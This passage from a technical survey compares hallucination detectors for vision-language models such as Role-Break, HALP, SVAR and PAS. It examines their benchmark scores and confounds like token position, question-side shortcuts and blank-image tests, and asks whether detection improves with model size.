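The effect on the score can be large. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 86.4% of POPE questions correctly. A detector that flags every answer that differs from LLaVA's, and no others, would flag 86.4% of the wrong answers and 13.6% of the right ones. Its AUROC would be 0.864 if ties count as half, but it would catch none of LLaVA's own errors.

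A real detector also picks up how strongly the model prefers its answer, which raises the score further. This is why even the probability of the forced answer, which needs no training, does well. In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection*, it had an AUPRC of 0.959 for LLaVA on the random version of POPE, close to the 0.979 of a trained classifier. High scores on forced answers show that the model's internal signals separate right from wrong answers, but not how many of the model's own errors a detector would catch.

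DHCP's results on AMBER suggest that a detector can score higher on forced answers than on answers the model gave itself. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested DHCP on LLaVA's own answers, it caught 54.6% of the wrong ones and flagged 13.9% of the right ones. With forced answers, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.939 for DHCP on the same model and benchmark. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 86% of wrong answers at the same false alarm rate. The two teams trained DHCP separately, so forced answers may not account for the whole gap.

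As controls on POPE, Wang and colleagues trained and tested Role-Break on forced "Yes" answers only and then on forced "No" answers only. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROCs were 0.966 and 0.969, about the same as for both answers together. A classifier given only the answer word scored 0.5, as it must when each answer is right half of the time. These controls show that Role-Break does more than recognise the word. They do not rule out that it detects a conflict between the forced answer and the model's own, because for most of the wrong "Yes" answers, the model would have answered "No" if it had not been forced.

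The generative benchmarks have less of this problem. COCO captions contain errors that VLMs made in their own writing. The M-HalDetect descriptions from Gunjal and colleagues also contain real errors, although InstructBLIP is the only model tested on its own text there. Role-Break's AUROC is 0.837 on InstructBLIP, close to the 0.852 on LLaVA. Scores on these two benchmarks are a better guide to how a detector would perform on a model's own output.

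### Reversing flagged answers

Wang and colleagues also tested Role-Break on answers that the VLMs chose themselves. They reversed every yes/no answer that the detector flagged, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues had done with DHCP. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the reversals.

| Model | POPE, before | POPE, after | AMBER, before | AMBER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 65.7% | 84.5% | 50.3% | 85.5% |
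| InstructBLIP | 84.1% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 83.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.4% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 93.2% |

Reversing answers helped every model. LLaVA's error rate on POPE fell only from 13.6% to 10.7%, about a fifth, although Role-Break's AUROC on forced answers was 0.970. This is the net reduction, since the detector also reverses some correct answers. On AMBER, the error rate fell by almost half. MiniGPT-4 improved most because it answers "yes" far too often, and reversing some of those answers corrects the bias.

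Most of the gain on POPE came from the random and popular versions. LLaVA and the two Qwen models gained almost nothing on the adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often appear together with those in the picture. This is discouraging for object hallucination, since a model makes the same kind of error when it adds a fork to a caption because the picture shows plates and a knife.

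DHCP did far better in its own test, where reversing answers raised LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE from 87.0% to 96.1%. It was trained on over 300,000 of LLaVA's own answers, whereas Role-Break was trained on about 4,800 forced answers for each version of POPE. More data and more realistic examples could both have helped.

But 96.1% is suspiciously high. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "present" labels and 1.7% of its "absent" labels are wrong, so someone who always answered correctly would match at most about 94.5% of the labels. DHCP probably learned some of the annotators' habits along with signs of real errors, which would also help explain its poor precision on images from GQA. Role-Break is trained and tested on labels from the same benchmark, so its smaller gains may partly have the same cause.

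### Cause or consequence

Wang and colleagues note that the departures Role-Break measures may cause hallucinations, result from them, or be part of attempted self-correction. If a head attends more to the image at "fork", for example, the detector can't distinguish whether the head caused the error by picking up a misleading patch or was gathering more evidence because earlier layers produced an uncertain result.

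Hallucinations may also arise through several mechanisms. When Wang and colleagues sorted the hallucinated mentions in LLaVA's captions into three groups by their departures, one group had unusually high attention to the image, another had unusually low attention to it, and the third relied heavily on the caption so far. The grouping method produces as many groups as one requests, so this is weak evidence for exactly three types. The three groups are consistent with the masking experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, in which hiding the most attended patches made some hallucinated objects disappear but not others.

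Restoring selected heads to their usual division of attention while the model writes could help separate these explanations. If "fork" then disappeared from the caption and real objects stayed, the departures would probably be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues did not run this experiment.

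## HALP, a probe that predicts hallucination before the model answers

Role-Break and the other trained detectors score words that the model has already written or that a researcher has fed to it. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, G and colleagues (2026) present a probe, also called HALP (Hallucination Prediction via Pre-Generation Probing), that estimates the risk of a hallucination from the picture and a question about it, before the model writes any tokens.

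TruthPrInt also predicts hallucinations in advance, but only one token ahead, and it scores one object at a time. HALP gives the whole answer a single score. If someone asks a VLM what is on the kitchen counter, HALP can flag the answer as risky but can't identify "fork" as the doubtful word. The probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, which Kogilathota and colleagues say is under 1% of the time needed to produce a full answer.

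### Three inputs from one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. Kogilathota and colleagues take three kinds of vector from it and train a separate probe on each:

- the pooled image features, which are the average of the image encoder's patch vectors before the projector converts them
- the hidden state of the last image token
- the hidden state of the last question token, from which the model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer.

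HALP samples the two hidden states at five depths: the first layer, the last layer, and about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. In total, it uses eleven probes for each VLM.

In the layout the HALP paper describes, the image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it. A probe on the image features or the last image token therefore gives the same score to every question about an image, even if the model answers some correctly and others wrongly.

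Each probe is a small neural network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and an output between 0 and 1. When its input is a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 2.3 million weights, far fewer than DHCP or VIB-Probe but over 700 times as many as Role-Break.

### Questions and labels

The dataset has 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. AMBER supplies 3,926 of them, HaloQuest 2,784 and POPE 1,230. The rest come from MME (a general test of VLMs), HallusionBench (which includes visual illusions) and MathVista (math problems with pictures). About 35% of the questions are about objects, and 66% have a yes/no answer.

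"Hallucination" here means roughly a wrong answer. Each VLM answered every question, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answer. Its lenient instructions were to flag an answer only if it contained something invented, contradicted the reference or was completely incorrect. GPT-4 did not see the picture, so it could not check details missing from the reference.

Three annotators labeled 200 examples to test GPT-4 as a judge. They agreed closely with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4 matched their consensus in 97% of cases. High agreement is easier to reach here because the VLMs hallucinated in only about one answer in ten. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 hallucinations, and a judge that never flagged anything would match 90% of the labels. The six disagreements could therefore involve a large share of the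 hallucinations.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. In *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024), the Gemini judge agreed with human raters in 93.4% of cases with a plain text prompt and 95.3% when it first had to extract the main point of each answer. HALP's judge used a plain prompt that asked for a 0 or a 1.

Another difficulty is that each label describes one answer, although a VLM that samples its words might answer differently next time. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), which studies text-only models, instead defines the risk for a prompt x as

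p* = Σₐ p(a | x)·1[a is incorrect],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a, and the last factor is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 otherwise. If a VLM would wrongly say "yes" with a probability of 0.55, the target is 0.55. HALP's label for the same question would be 1 or 0, depending on the answer the model happened to give.

### Accuracy in eight models

Kogilathota and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. The table shows AUROCs, with only the final layer included for the last image token.

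| Model | Image features | Last image token | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, final layer | Last question token, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.504 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| Phi-4-VL (5.6B) | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.931 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.768 | 0.919 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
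| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.614 | 0.672 |
| LLaVA (7B or 8B) | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

The paper is inconsistent about which LLaVA model it used. It calls the model LLaVA-Next-8B in the main results, LLaVA-1.5-8B in the experiment description and LLaVA-1.5-7B in the appendix. LLaVA-1.5-7B seems most likely, because the paper's download link leads to that model.

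In seven of the eight models, the question-token probe reaches about 0.90 to 0.93 at the final layer. In most models, it does slightly better halfway or three quarters of the way through the layers. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose some other information. However, they compared layers on the test questions, which slightly inflates the best layer's score.

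FastVLM-7B is the exception, with 0.614. Kogilathota and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which they suggest may integrate image and text more weakly. They did not test this, and an error in locating the right token could produce a similar result.

Many of the probes' alarms were still false. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the probe for Gemma caught 71% of the hallucinations, and 57% of its alarms were correct. The probe for Qwen2.5-VL caught 57% of the hallucinations, and 49% of its alarms were correct. These figures are slightly optimistic because the thresholds were chosen using the test questions.

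HALP reports an average AUROC of 0.878 for object questions and 0.804 for attribute questions, but the two labels may have been swapped in the results. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which category has 3,493 questions and which has 1,622.

### No clear effect of size

The probe scores 0.901 on the smallest model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, compared with 0.896 on the 11B Llama and 0.935 on the 12B Gemma. Kogilathota and colleagues conclude from the SmolVLM2 result that detection does not strictly depend on scale. This is right for these models, since the probe works well on one with 2.2 billion parameters.

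Gemma's lead is weak evidence that larger models are easier to monitor. With about 200 hallucinated answers among 2,000 test questions, an AUROC near 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the gap between Gemma and SmolVLM2. The gap also depends on the layer probed, and it is only 0.005 three quarters of the way through the models' layers, where Gemma scores 0.932 and SmolVLM2 scores 0.927.

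Scores differ much more among models of the same size. FastVLM, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo all have about seven billion parameters, but they score 0.614, 0.915 and 0.919. The eight models differ in developer, image encoder, language model and training data, and any of these differences could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

Each VLM also makes different mistakes, so each probe has a different task. On questions about relations between objects, LLaVA hallucinated in 15.3% of its answers and Qwen2.5-VL in 0.9%. A model that fails mainly on one kind of question may be easier to predict than one whose errors are scattered. Comparing sizes within one model family would remove some of these differences, but HALP includes only one model from each family and covers a narrow range of sizes. Kogilathota and colleagues acknowledge that larger models remain underexplored.

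### Predicting errors from the question alone

A probe could score well by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, even if it detects little about whether the model has understood the picture. A classifier that sees only the question, or only the name of its benchmark, would test for this, but Kogilathota and colleagues report neither.

The benchmarks differ enough for this to matter. People wrote HaloQuest's questions to mislead models, for example by asking about something that isn't in the picture or that can't be determined from it. When Wang, Bingham and colleagues tested open VLMs on HaloQuest in 2024, human raters accepted at most 35.9% of any model's answers. HALP's models are newer and make fewer errors overall, but suppose they still failed on 30% of the HaloQuest questions and 3% of the others. A detector that flagged every HaloQuest question and nothing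 else would then have an AUROC of 0.79.

This could also explain why image features alone reach 0.61 to 0.79 without information about the question. More than half of HaloQuest's entries use AI-generated pictures, often of strange scenes, such as a dog wearing a newspaper costume. A probe that recognises such pictures can predict a higher risk of hallucination without detecting a failure of perception.

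*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a different weakness. It uses the question "Is there a {object} in this image?" only for absent objects, so the wording reveals that the correct answer is "no", and the model is wrong whenever it is about to say "yes". VLMs lean towards "yes", and LLaVA-1.5 failed to say "no" to 28.5% of these questions.

The hidden state at the last question token probably also reveals the model's coming answer, since the model computes its first answer token from it. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that this hidden state steers the first token towards the content of the image. A probe could therefore detect the error by combining the expected "no" with the coming "yes", without any information about whether the picture contains a fork. POPE has similar questions with balanced answers, but they usually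 use "in the image" rather than "in this image", which is enough to tell the two benchmarks apart.

The first-layer scores suggest that simple cues matter. For Phi-4-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, the question-token probe scores about 0.86 at the first layer, before the model has done most of its processing, and only 0.03 to 0.05 higher at the final layer. For LLaVA and SmolVLM2, the first-layer score is about 0.50, perhaps because the last token is a fixed part of the prompt and does not yet contain any information from the question.

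Averaged over the models, HALP's question-token probe scores 0.873 overall, but between 0.456 and 0.863 within eight subject areas, such as reading text or recognising attributes. The overall score can exceed all eight only if the probe is better at ranking questions from different areas against each other than questions from the same area. But the probe scores about 0.86 in each of the two largest areas, which contain 60% of the questions, so subject area explains only a small part of its accuracy. Differences between benchmarks or question formats within an area could explain more.

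Such effects can be large in text-only models. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. They gave the questions to a separate 22.7-million-parameter text encoder and trained a classifier on its output, so the classifier had no access to Llama's internal signals. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

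On one of these datasets, ParaRel, a probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.888, compared with 0.826 for the question-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subject areas missing from the training data, the probe fell to 0.703 and the question-only classifier to 0.576. The hidden states therefore contained information about what Llama knew, but much of the original score came from the questions. The same could be true of HALP, although the effect may be larger or smaller for questions about pictures.

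### Transfer to new pictures and benchmarks

HALP's training and test questions come from the same six benchmarks. Kogilathota and colleagues did not test the probes on a benchmark left out of training, which would show how much the probes depend on familiar kinds of question, but they list the reliance on benchmarks as a limitation. They also trained new probes for each VLM, so their statement that the probes generalise across architectures is not evidence that a trained probe works on another model.

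Some images in the test set may also appear in training. Kogilathota and colleagues describe a split that balances question types, but they don't mention keeping all the questions about an image on the same side of the split. AMBER has 1,004 images, so the 3,926 questions from it must average nearly four per image. With a random split, most of the AMBER images in the test set would also appear in training. A probe could then learn which images tend to cause errors, which would inflate the scores, especially for the two inputs that depend only on the image.

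HALP also does not compare its probe with the model's output confidence, which is available from the same forward pass and needs no training. On VQA v2, output confidence beat the hidden-state probe for two of the three VLMs that Mann, Xia and colleagues tested.

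## A test of what the detectors rely on

Part of HALP's accuracy may come from the question instead of the picture. Caption detectors can also take a shortcut by relying on an object's position, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much seven detectors depend on this pattern, using captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO images.

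All seven detectors are untrained scores, so the study includes no trained probes. NLL and entropy use output probabilities, while internal confidence, contextual lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS use internal signals. Chen and colleagues used 500 separate images to choose layers and similar settings for VLMs that the original papers had not covered. As a result, SVAR uses layers 5 to 18 in LLaVA-1.5-7B but layers 2 to 21 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

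### Token position as a baseline

The baseline they added scores each object by the number of tokens from the start of the caption to the object's first mention. If "fork" is the 60th token, its score is 60. The baseline uses neither the picture nor the meaning of the words, yet its average AUROC is 0.797, compared with 0.813 for SVAR, the best of the seven detectors. The averages cover the five VLMs in the table and LLaVA-1.5-13B.

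| Model | Position | SVAR | PAS | GLSim | Internal confidence | Contextual lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.674 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.696 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.539 |
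| Average of six | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.762 | 0.732 |

Dividing the position by the caption's length raises the average to 0.805. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it gives 0.847, higher than any of the seven detectors. This version can only be calculated after the caption is finished.

These results also help settle a disagreement about GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Park and Li measured 0.837, while Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 0.641. Chen and colleagues, who designed none of the scores, measured 0.835, which supports Park and Li. They also measured 0.840 for PAS, which matches what Hoang-Xuan and colleagues reported for PAS, their own score. Counting tokens works about as well as either score on this model.

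Position does less well on the newer VLMs, where the best detector scores 0.04 to 0.08 higher. The gap is also wider in AUPRC, where position averages 0.455 and SVAR averages 0.504. On Objects365, another collection of labeled photographs, position averages 0.660, barely above entropy (0.644), while GLSim reaches 0.714. Qwen3-VL's hallucinations on Objects365 do not reliably come late in its output, and position falls to 0.568 for that model while SVAR still scores 0.715. SVAR must therefore use something besides position in that case.

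Label errors do not seem to explain the main results. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that did not refer to objects in the picture, such as "phone" in "phone number". This removed 10% to 15% of the mentions for the three newer VLMs in the table, but the detectors' relative performance changed little.

### Why hallucinations come late

One common explanation for why longer responses contain more hallucinations is that errors accumulate as a model writes. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested whether length itself is responsible. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images and changed what the models had left to describe. In one test they cropped each image to about a third of its area. In another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details.

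In both tests, hallucinations came earlier in the response, and adding more descriptive sentences moved them earlier still. If length alone caused the errors, these changes should have made little difference. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model first describes what it recognises, then fills out the description with objects that would suit the scene. In the kitchen photograph, it would name the plates, knife and spoon before adding a fork.

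Each model also answered five different prompts per image. If a hallucinated object is counted once for each response that named it, only about 30% of these objects appeared in a single response. The rest appeared in more than one, which suggests that a given image tends to produce particular errors.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that VLMs may mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. Under either explanation, an object's position in the response predicts hallucination only if the model starts with the objects it recognises best.

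### Deleting and replacing earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores from contextual lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the mention's position. This alone doesn't show that the detectors rely on position. Hallucinations come late, so even a perfect detector would give later mentions higher scores on average.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed each object's position directly. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the sentences before the object's own, and recomputed the scores. If a detector relies on position, the hallucination score should fall. But deleting the earlier sentences also removes their content, so in a second test the researchers replaced those sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the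 content but leaves the object in almost the same place.

The share of the change due to position is then roughly

(change after deletion − change after replacement) / change after deletion.

If deletion lowered a score by 1.0 and replacement lowered it by 0.3, position would account for 70% of the change. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the change for contextual lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal confidence did not change because it uses only image tokens that come before the caption.

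The results for PAS and SVAR support the earlier suspicion that both scores largely track how much text the model has written. But the percentages measure changes in the scores, not accuracy, so the 93% for SVAR does not mean that 93% of its ability to detect hallucinations comes from position. The scores also changed less with position on the newer VLMs, although the two attention scores still depended on it.

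NLL and entropy moved in the other direction. An object's name is harder to predict without the sentences before it, so deleting them tends to raise both scores, which marks the object as more likely to be hallucinated. Position accounted for about 46% of the increase in NLL.

### Replacing the picture with a blank image

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether the detectors use the picture. They gave each VLM a plain gray image in place of the original photograph, along with the caption it had written for that photograph, and kept the original labels. A detector that depends on the picture should then do no better than guessing, which would give an AUPRC of about 0.23 on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

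The accuracy of NLL, entropy and internal confidence fell to or below this level. Contextual lens and GLSim ended slightly above it. SVAR and PAS kept most of their accuracy on both LLaVA models and on InstructBLIP, so their accuracy on those models depends little on what the photograph shows. Some of the remaining accuracy could come from the caption's words as well as from position, because the model generated the caption from the real photograph.

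The result depends on the VLM. SVAR lost accuracy on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and PAS lost accuracy on InternVL2, so the same formula can reflect visual information in one model and mostly position in another. SVAR was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B, so a newer model does not guarantee an improvement.

When Chen and colleagues had VLMs process each other's captions, detector accuracy also depended on which VLM processed the caption. Whichever of four VLMs had written the caption, GLSim always did worst when it used Qwen3-VL's internal signals, and contextual lens always did worst with Gemma-4's. This suggests that these detectors fail on some VLMs more because of how those models represent images and text than because of how they write captions.

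### Language-based and image-sensitive hallucinations

The gray image can also separate two kinds of hallucination. Chen and colleagues call a hallucination language-based if the model, given the gray image, still predicts the hallucinated object at the same point in the caption, and image-sensitive if it doesn't. A fork that follows "a knife and a" would probably be language-based, while a fork that comes from mistaking a blurry spoon for one would be image-sensitive.

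On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five scores based on internal signals beat the output-probability scores, NLL and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC on language-based hallucinations. On image-sensitive hallucinations, they had no clear advantage, and some trailed the output-probability scores by up to 0.11. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, NLL and entropy beat all five. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage of internal signals comes from detecting language-based hallucinations.

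The test's way of dividing hallucinations probably exaggerates this difference. A language-based hallucination is, by definition, a word to which the model gives the highest probability even without the photograph. That word will often have a high probability with the photograph too, and NLL will then miss it. The language-based group therefore contains many of the cases that are hardest for NLL. The weak results on image-sensitive hallucinations are more informative, because they show that access to internal signals did not help these scores much when the model seems to have misread the picture.

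### Asking for the smallest objects first

The tests so far change a detector's input after the caption is written. Chen and colleagues also changed the order in which the captions describe things, by asking for the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" first and the most prominent objects afterwards. Someone who cannot see a picture might want such a description when looking for a small object in it.

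Hallucinations then came much earlier. To keep the comparison fair, the main analysis used only objects that the VLM named for the same image under both prompts. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position did no better than NLL or entropy, and SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. Internal confidence, contextual lens and GLSim all did better than the two attention scores. The drop for SVAR and PAS was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP but smaller on the three newer VLMs.

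Asking for the most obvious objects first had the opposite effect. Position averaged 0.809 over the six VLMs, and SVAR averaged 0.808. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B look wrong, however, because every figure is identical to the one from the original prompt. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is insensitive to the wording, but a copying error or a reused set of captions seems more likely.

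A detector that works on ordinary captions can thus fail when a user asks for the same information in a different order. This is a practical weakness because VLM users choose their own prompts.

### Combining detectors

Different scores may still make different mistakes, in which case combining them should help. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on captions for 5,000 other COCO images, starting with position and adding detectors in groups. These are the AUPRCs for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

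| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Position, SVAR, PAS | 0.53 |
| The above plus contextual lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| The above plus internal confidence | 0.66 |
| The above plus NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added little to position on this model. Dividing position by caption length gives 0.56 without any detector, more than SVAR and PAS added together. NLL and entropy are weak detectors on their own but raised the score by 0.05, probably because they detect uncertain words anywhere in the caption. The full combination reached an AUROC of 0.89, about 0.06 above position alone.

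The gains depend on the VLM. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS added substantially to position, and NLL and entropy added less. On Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, nothing after contextual lens and GLSim made much difference.

The combination learns from labels, so it is a small trained detector. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) combines detectors that were already trained. It fits a separate logistic regression to each attention head's output and to each layer's hidden state, keeps the best ones, and selects up to ten that work well together. A final logistic regression then combines their predictions.

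They scored whole answers to questions about images, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against a reference. These are the AUROCs on CRAG-MM, a benchmark with 3,874 questions:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.744 |
| Combined heads | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.800 |
| Best single layer | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Combined layers | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
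| Combined heads and layers | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

Combining heads helped by 0.03 to 0.06, which fits the evidence from Role-Break that the information is spread over many heads. Combining layers barely helped, probably because each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer before, so the layers contain much of the same information. Using both heads and layers improved on the better of the two by at most 0.003. On MMMU-Pro, the second benchmark, combined layers did better without the heads for all three VLMs.

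Miyazato and colleagues got a larger improvement from a simpler step. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to compress each hidden state to the size of a head's output. This raised the best single layer's score from 0.755 to 0.857 on Llama and by a similar amount on the other two VLMs. The probe on the full hidden state was probably overfitting, since it had about 4,000 inputs and only about 3,100 training examples.

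Combining detectors also slowed the study's implementation, which took 2.5 seconds to produce an answer without detection, 3.1 with combined heads and 5.2 with heads and layers. The gains may not carry over to object mentions in captions, because the study averages internal signals over the whole answer. Wrong answers were also far more common on CRAG-MM, at about 80%, than hallucinated mentions are in captions.

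### How far the criticism reaches trained probes

The Princeton results do not apply directly to trained probes, which can give more weight to the heads that respond to the picture. But a probe can also learn to use position from the same inputs, and ordinary training rewards this.

HaloProbe deals with the problem most openly because it models position and repetition separately, but these features still contribute a lot to its results. Zohrabi and colleagues removed parts of HaloProbe and tested how well each version improved LLaVA's captions when used in three ways. On average, 19.4% of captions named an absent object with the full method. Removing position and repetition raised the share to 36.1%, while removing the separate attention values for each head raised it to only 22.0%.

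In HaloProbe's detection test, which replaced inputs with noise, attention mattered more than caption features, the reverse of the caption test's result. The caption test measures only the hallucinations that remain, so it cannot show whether a version also removed more real objects. The detection test is therefore better evidence of what HaloProbe uses, but caption features helped in both.

Wang and colleagues' position-matched check for Role-Break is evidence that attention contains information beyond position. But the check concerns the average attention pattern, and their main comparison has no position baseline, so it is unclear how high the detector's AUROC would be without position information.

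Another of their results is a reason for caution. Averaged over six VLMs, Role-Break scored 0.919 on COCO captions when restricted to the first quarter of the layers, close to its 0.946 with all layers. On POPE, the same restriction lowered its score from 0.965 to 0.791. Every POPE answer comes directly after the question, so position in a caption cannot help there. The early layers have done little processing of the image, so their heads may do well on captions mainly by tracking position. They could also be responding to which object the model is naming.

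MetaToken uses relative position as an input but does not isolate its effect with a matched test. The VIB-Probe and DHCP papers report no position control for their caption results. For hidden-state probes, Sun and colleagues' experiment with and without the image is the closest to a blank-image test. It suggests that trained probes can have the same weakness.

A direct test would train each probe on ordinary captions and then, without retraining, apply it to captions that describe the smallest objects first. It would use only first mentions, to exclude repetition, and compare hallucinated and faithful mentions at the same position:

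matched AUROC = P(score of hallucinated mention > score of faithful mention | same position).

Ties count as half, so a detector based only on position gets exactly 0.5. Comparing mentions of the same kind of object, such as real forks with hallucinated forks, would also stop a probe from scoring well by learning which objects VLMs tend to hallucinate. Repeating the test with a gray image would then show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the picture.

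Zohrabi and colleagues have come closest to this by testing HaloProbe's main network on position-balanced data, but they did not control for repetition or use captions written in a different order. The other trained probes have not yet been tested even on position-balanced data.

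## Detector accuracy in vision-language models of different sizes

HALP's scores varied so much between model families that any effect of size was hard to see. LLaVA-1.5 allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions, with about 7 and 13 billion parameters, use the same image encoder and training data and differ mainly in the language model. The 13B version has 40 layers instead of 32, 1,600 attention heads instead of 1,024, and hidden states of 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096.

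Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both studied both versions. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a new untrained score on both. The user pbcong published two self-reported model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models: *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)* and *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B (hallucination detection)*. They describe probes that read the model's hidden states while it answers a yes/no question about an object.

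The table shows their results for objects mentioned in captions of COCO images. The verify probe's scores are average precision, and all the others are AUROCs.

| Detector | Tested by | 7B | 13B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-Break | Wang and colleagues | 0.929 | 0.939 | +0.010 |
| VIB-Probe | Wang and colleagues | 0.910 | 0.907 | −0.003 |
| MetaToken | Wang and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.880 | −0.004 |
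| Probe on last hidden state | Wang and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.876 | −0.008 |
| DHCP | Wang and colleagues | 0.820 | 0.791 | −0.029 |
| PAS | Chen and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.834 | −0.006 |
| GLSim | Chen and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.828 | −0.007 |
| SVAR | Chen and colleagues | 0.811 | 0.814 | +0.003 |
| Contextual lens | Chen and colleagues | 0.793 | 0.823 | +0.030 |
| Internal confidence | Chen and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.748 | −0.038 |
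| Entropy | Chen and colleagues | 0.734 | 0.736 | +0.002 |
| Negative log likelihood | Chen and colleagues | 0.724 | 0.722 | −0.002 |
| Token position | Chen and colleagues | 0.834 | 0.832 | −0.002 |
| Segmentation-based attention entropy | Song and colleagues | 0.766 | 0.757 | −0.009 |
| SVAR | Song and colleagues | 0.749 | 0.747 | −0.002 |
| Verify probe (average precision) | its developer | 0.876 | 0.883 | +0.007 |

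Eleven of the 16 scores fall and five rise, but only three change by more than 0.01. Of these, DHCP and internal confidence get worse, and contextual lens gets better.

Chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Jiang and colleagues found about three object mentions per image in LLaVA's captions. At that rate, the 5,000 images that Chen and colleagues used would give about 15,000 mentions, and the margin of error for a difference between the two versions would be a little over 0.01. Song and colleagues used 1,000 images, so their margin would be nearly 0.03.

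The drop in internal confidence may come from the eight extra layers, which raise the number of chances for a false match between a patch and the object's name from 18,432 to 23,040. A single false match is enough to distort this score. The gain for contextual lens is harder to explain because the method compares hidden states from chosen layers, so the gain could come as easily from a better choice of layers as from a clearer signal.

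SVAR and PAS barely change. This is expected if they mostly track position in both versions, since position predicts hallucination almost equally well in the two sets of captions.

### Do attention signals get clearer?

Wang and colleagues report consistent gains from 7B to 13B and conclude that the way heads divide their attention becomes a clearer signal in larger models. Role-Break does improve on all four of their benchmarks, but the other trained detectors do not. These are the AUROCs on the three benchmarks other than COCO captions, with the 7B score first:

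| Detector | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-Break | 0.970 → 0.972 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.852 → 0.858 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.949 → 0.958 | 0.964 → 0.967 | 0.826 → 0.837 |
| MetaToken | 0.936 → 0.931 | 0.964 → 0.972 | 0.815 → 0.804 |
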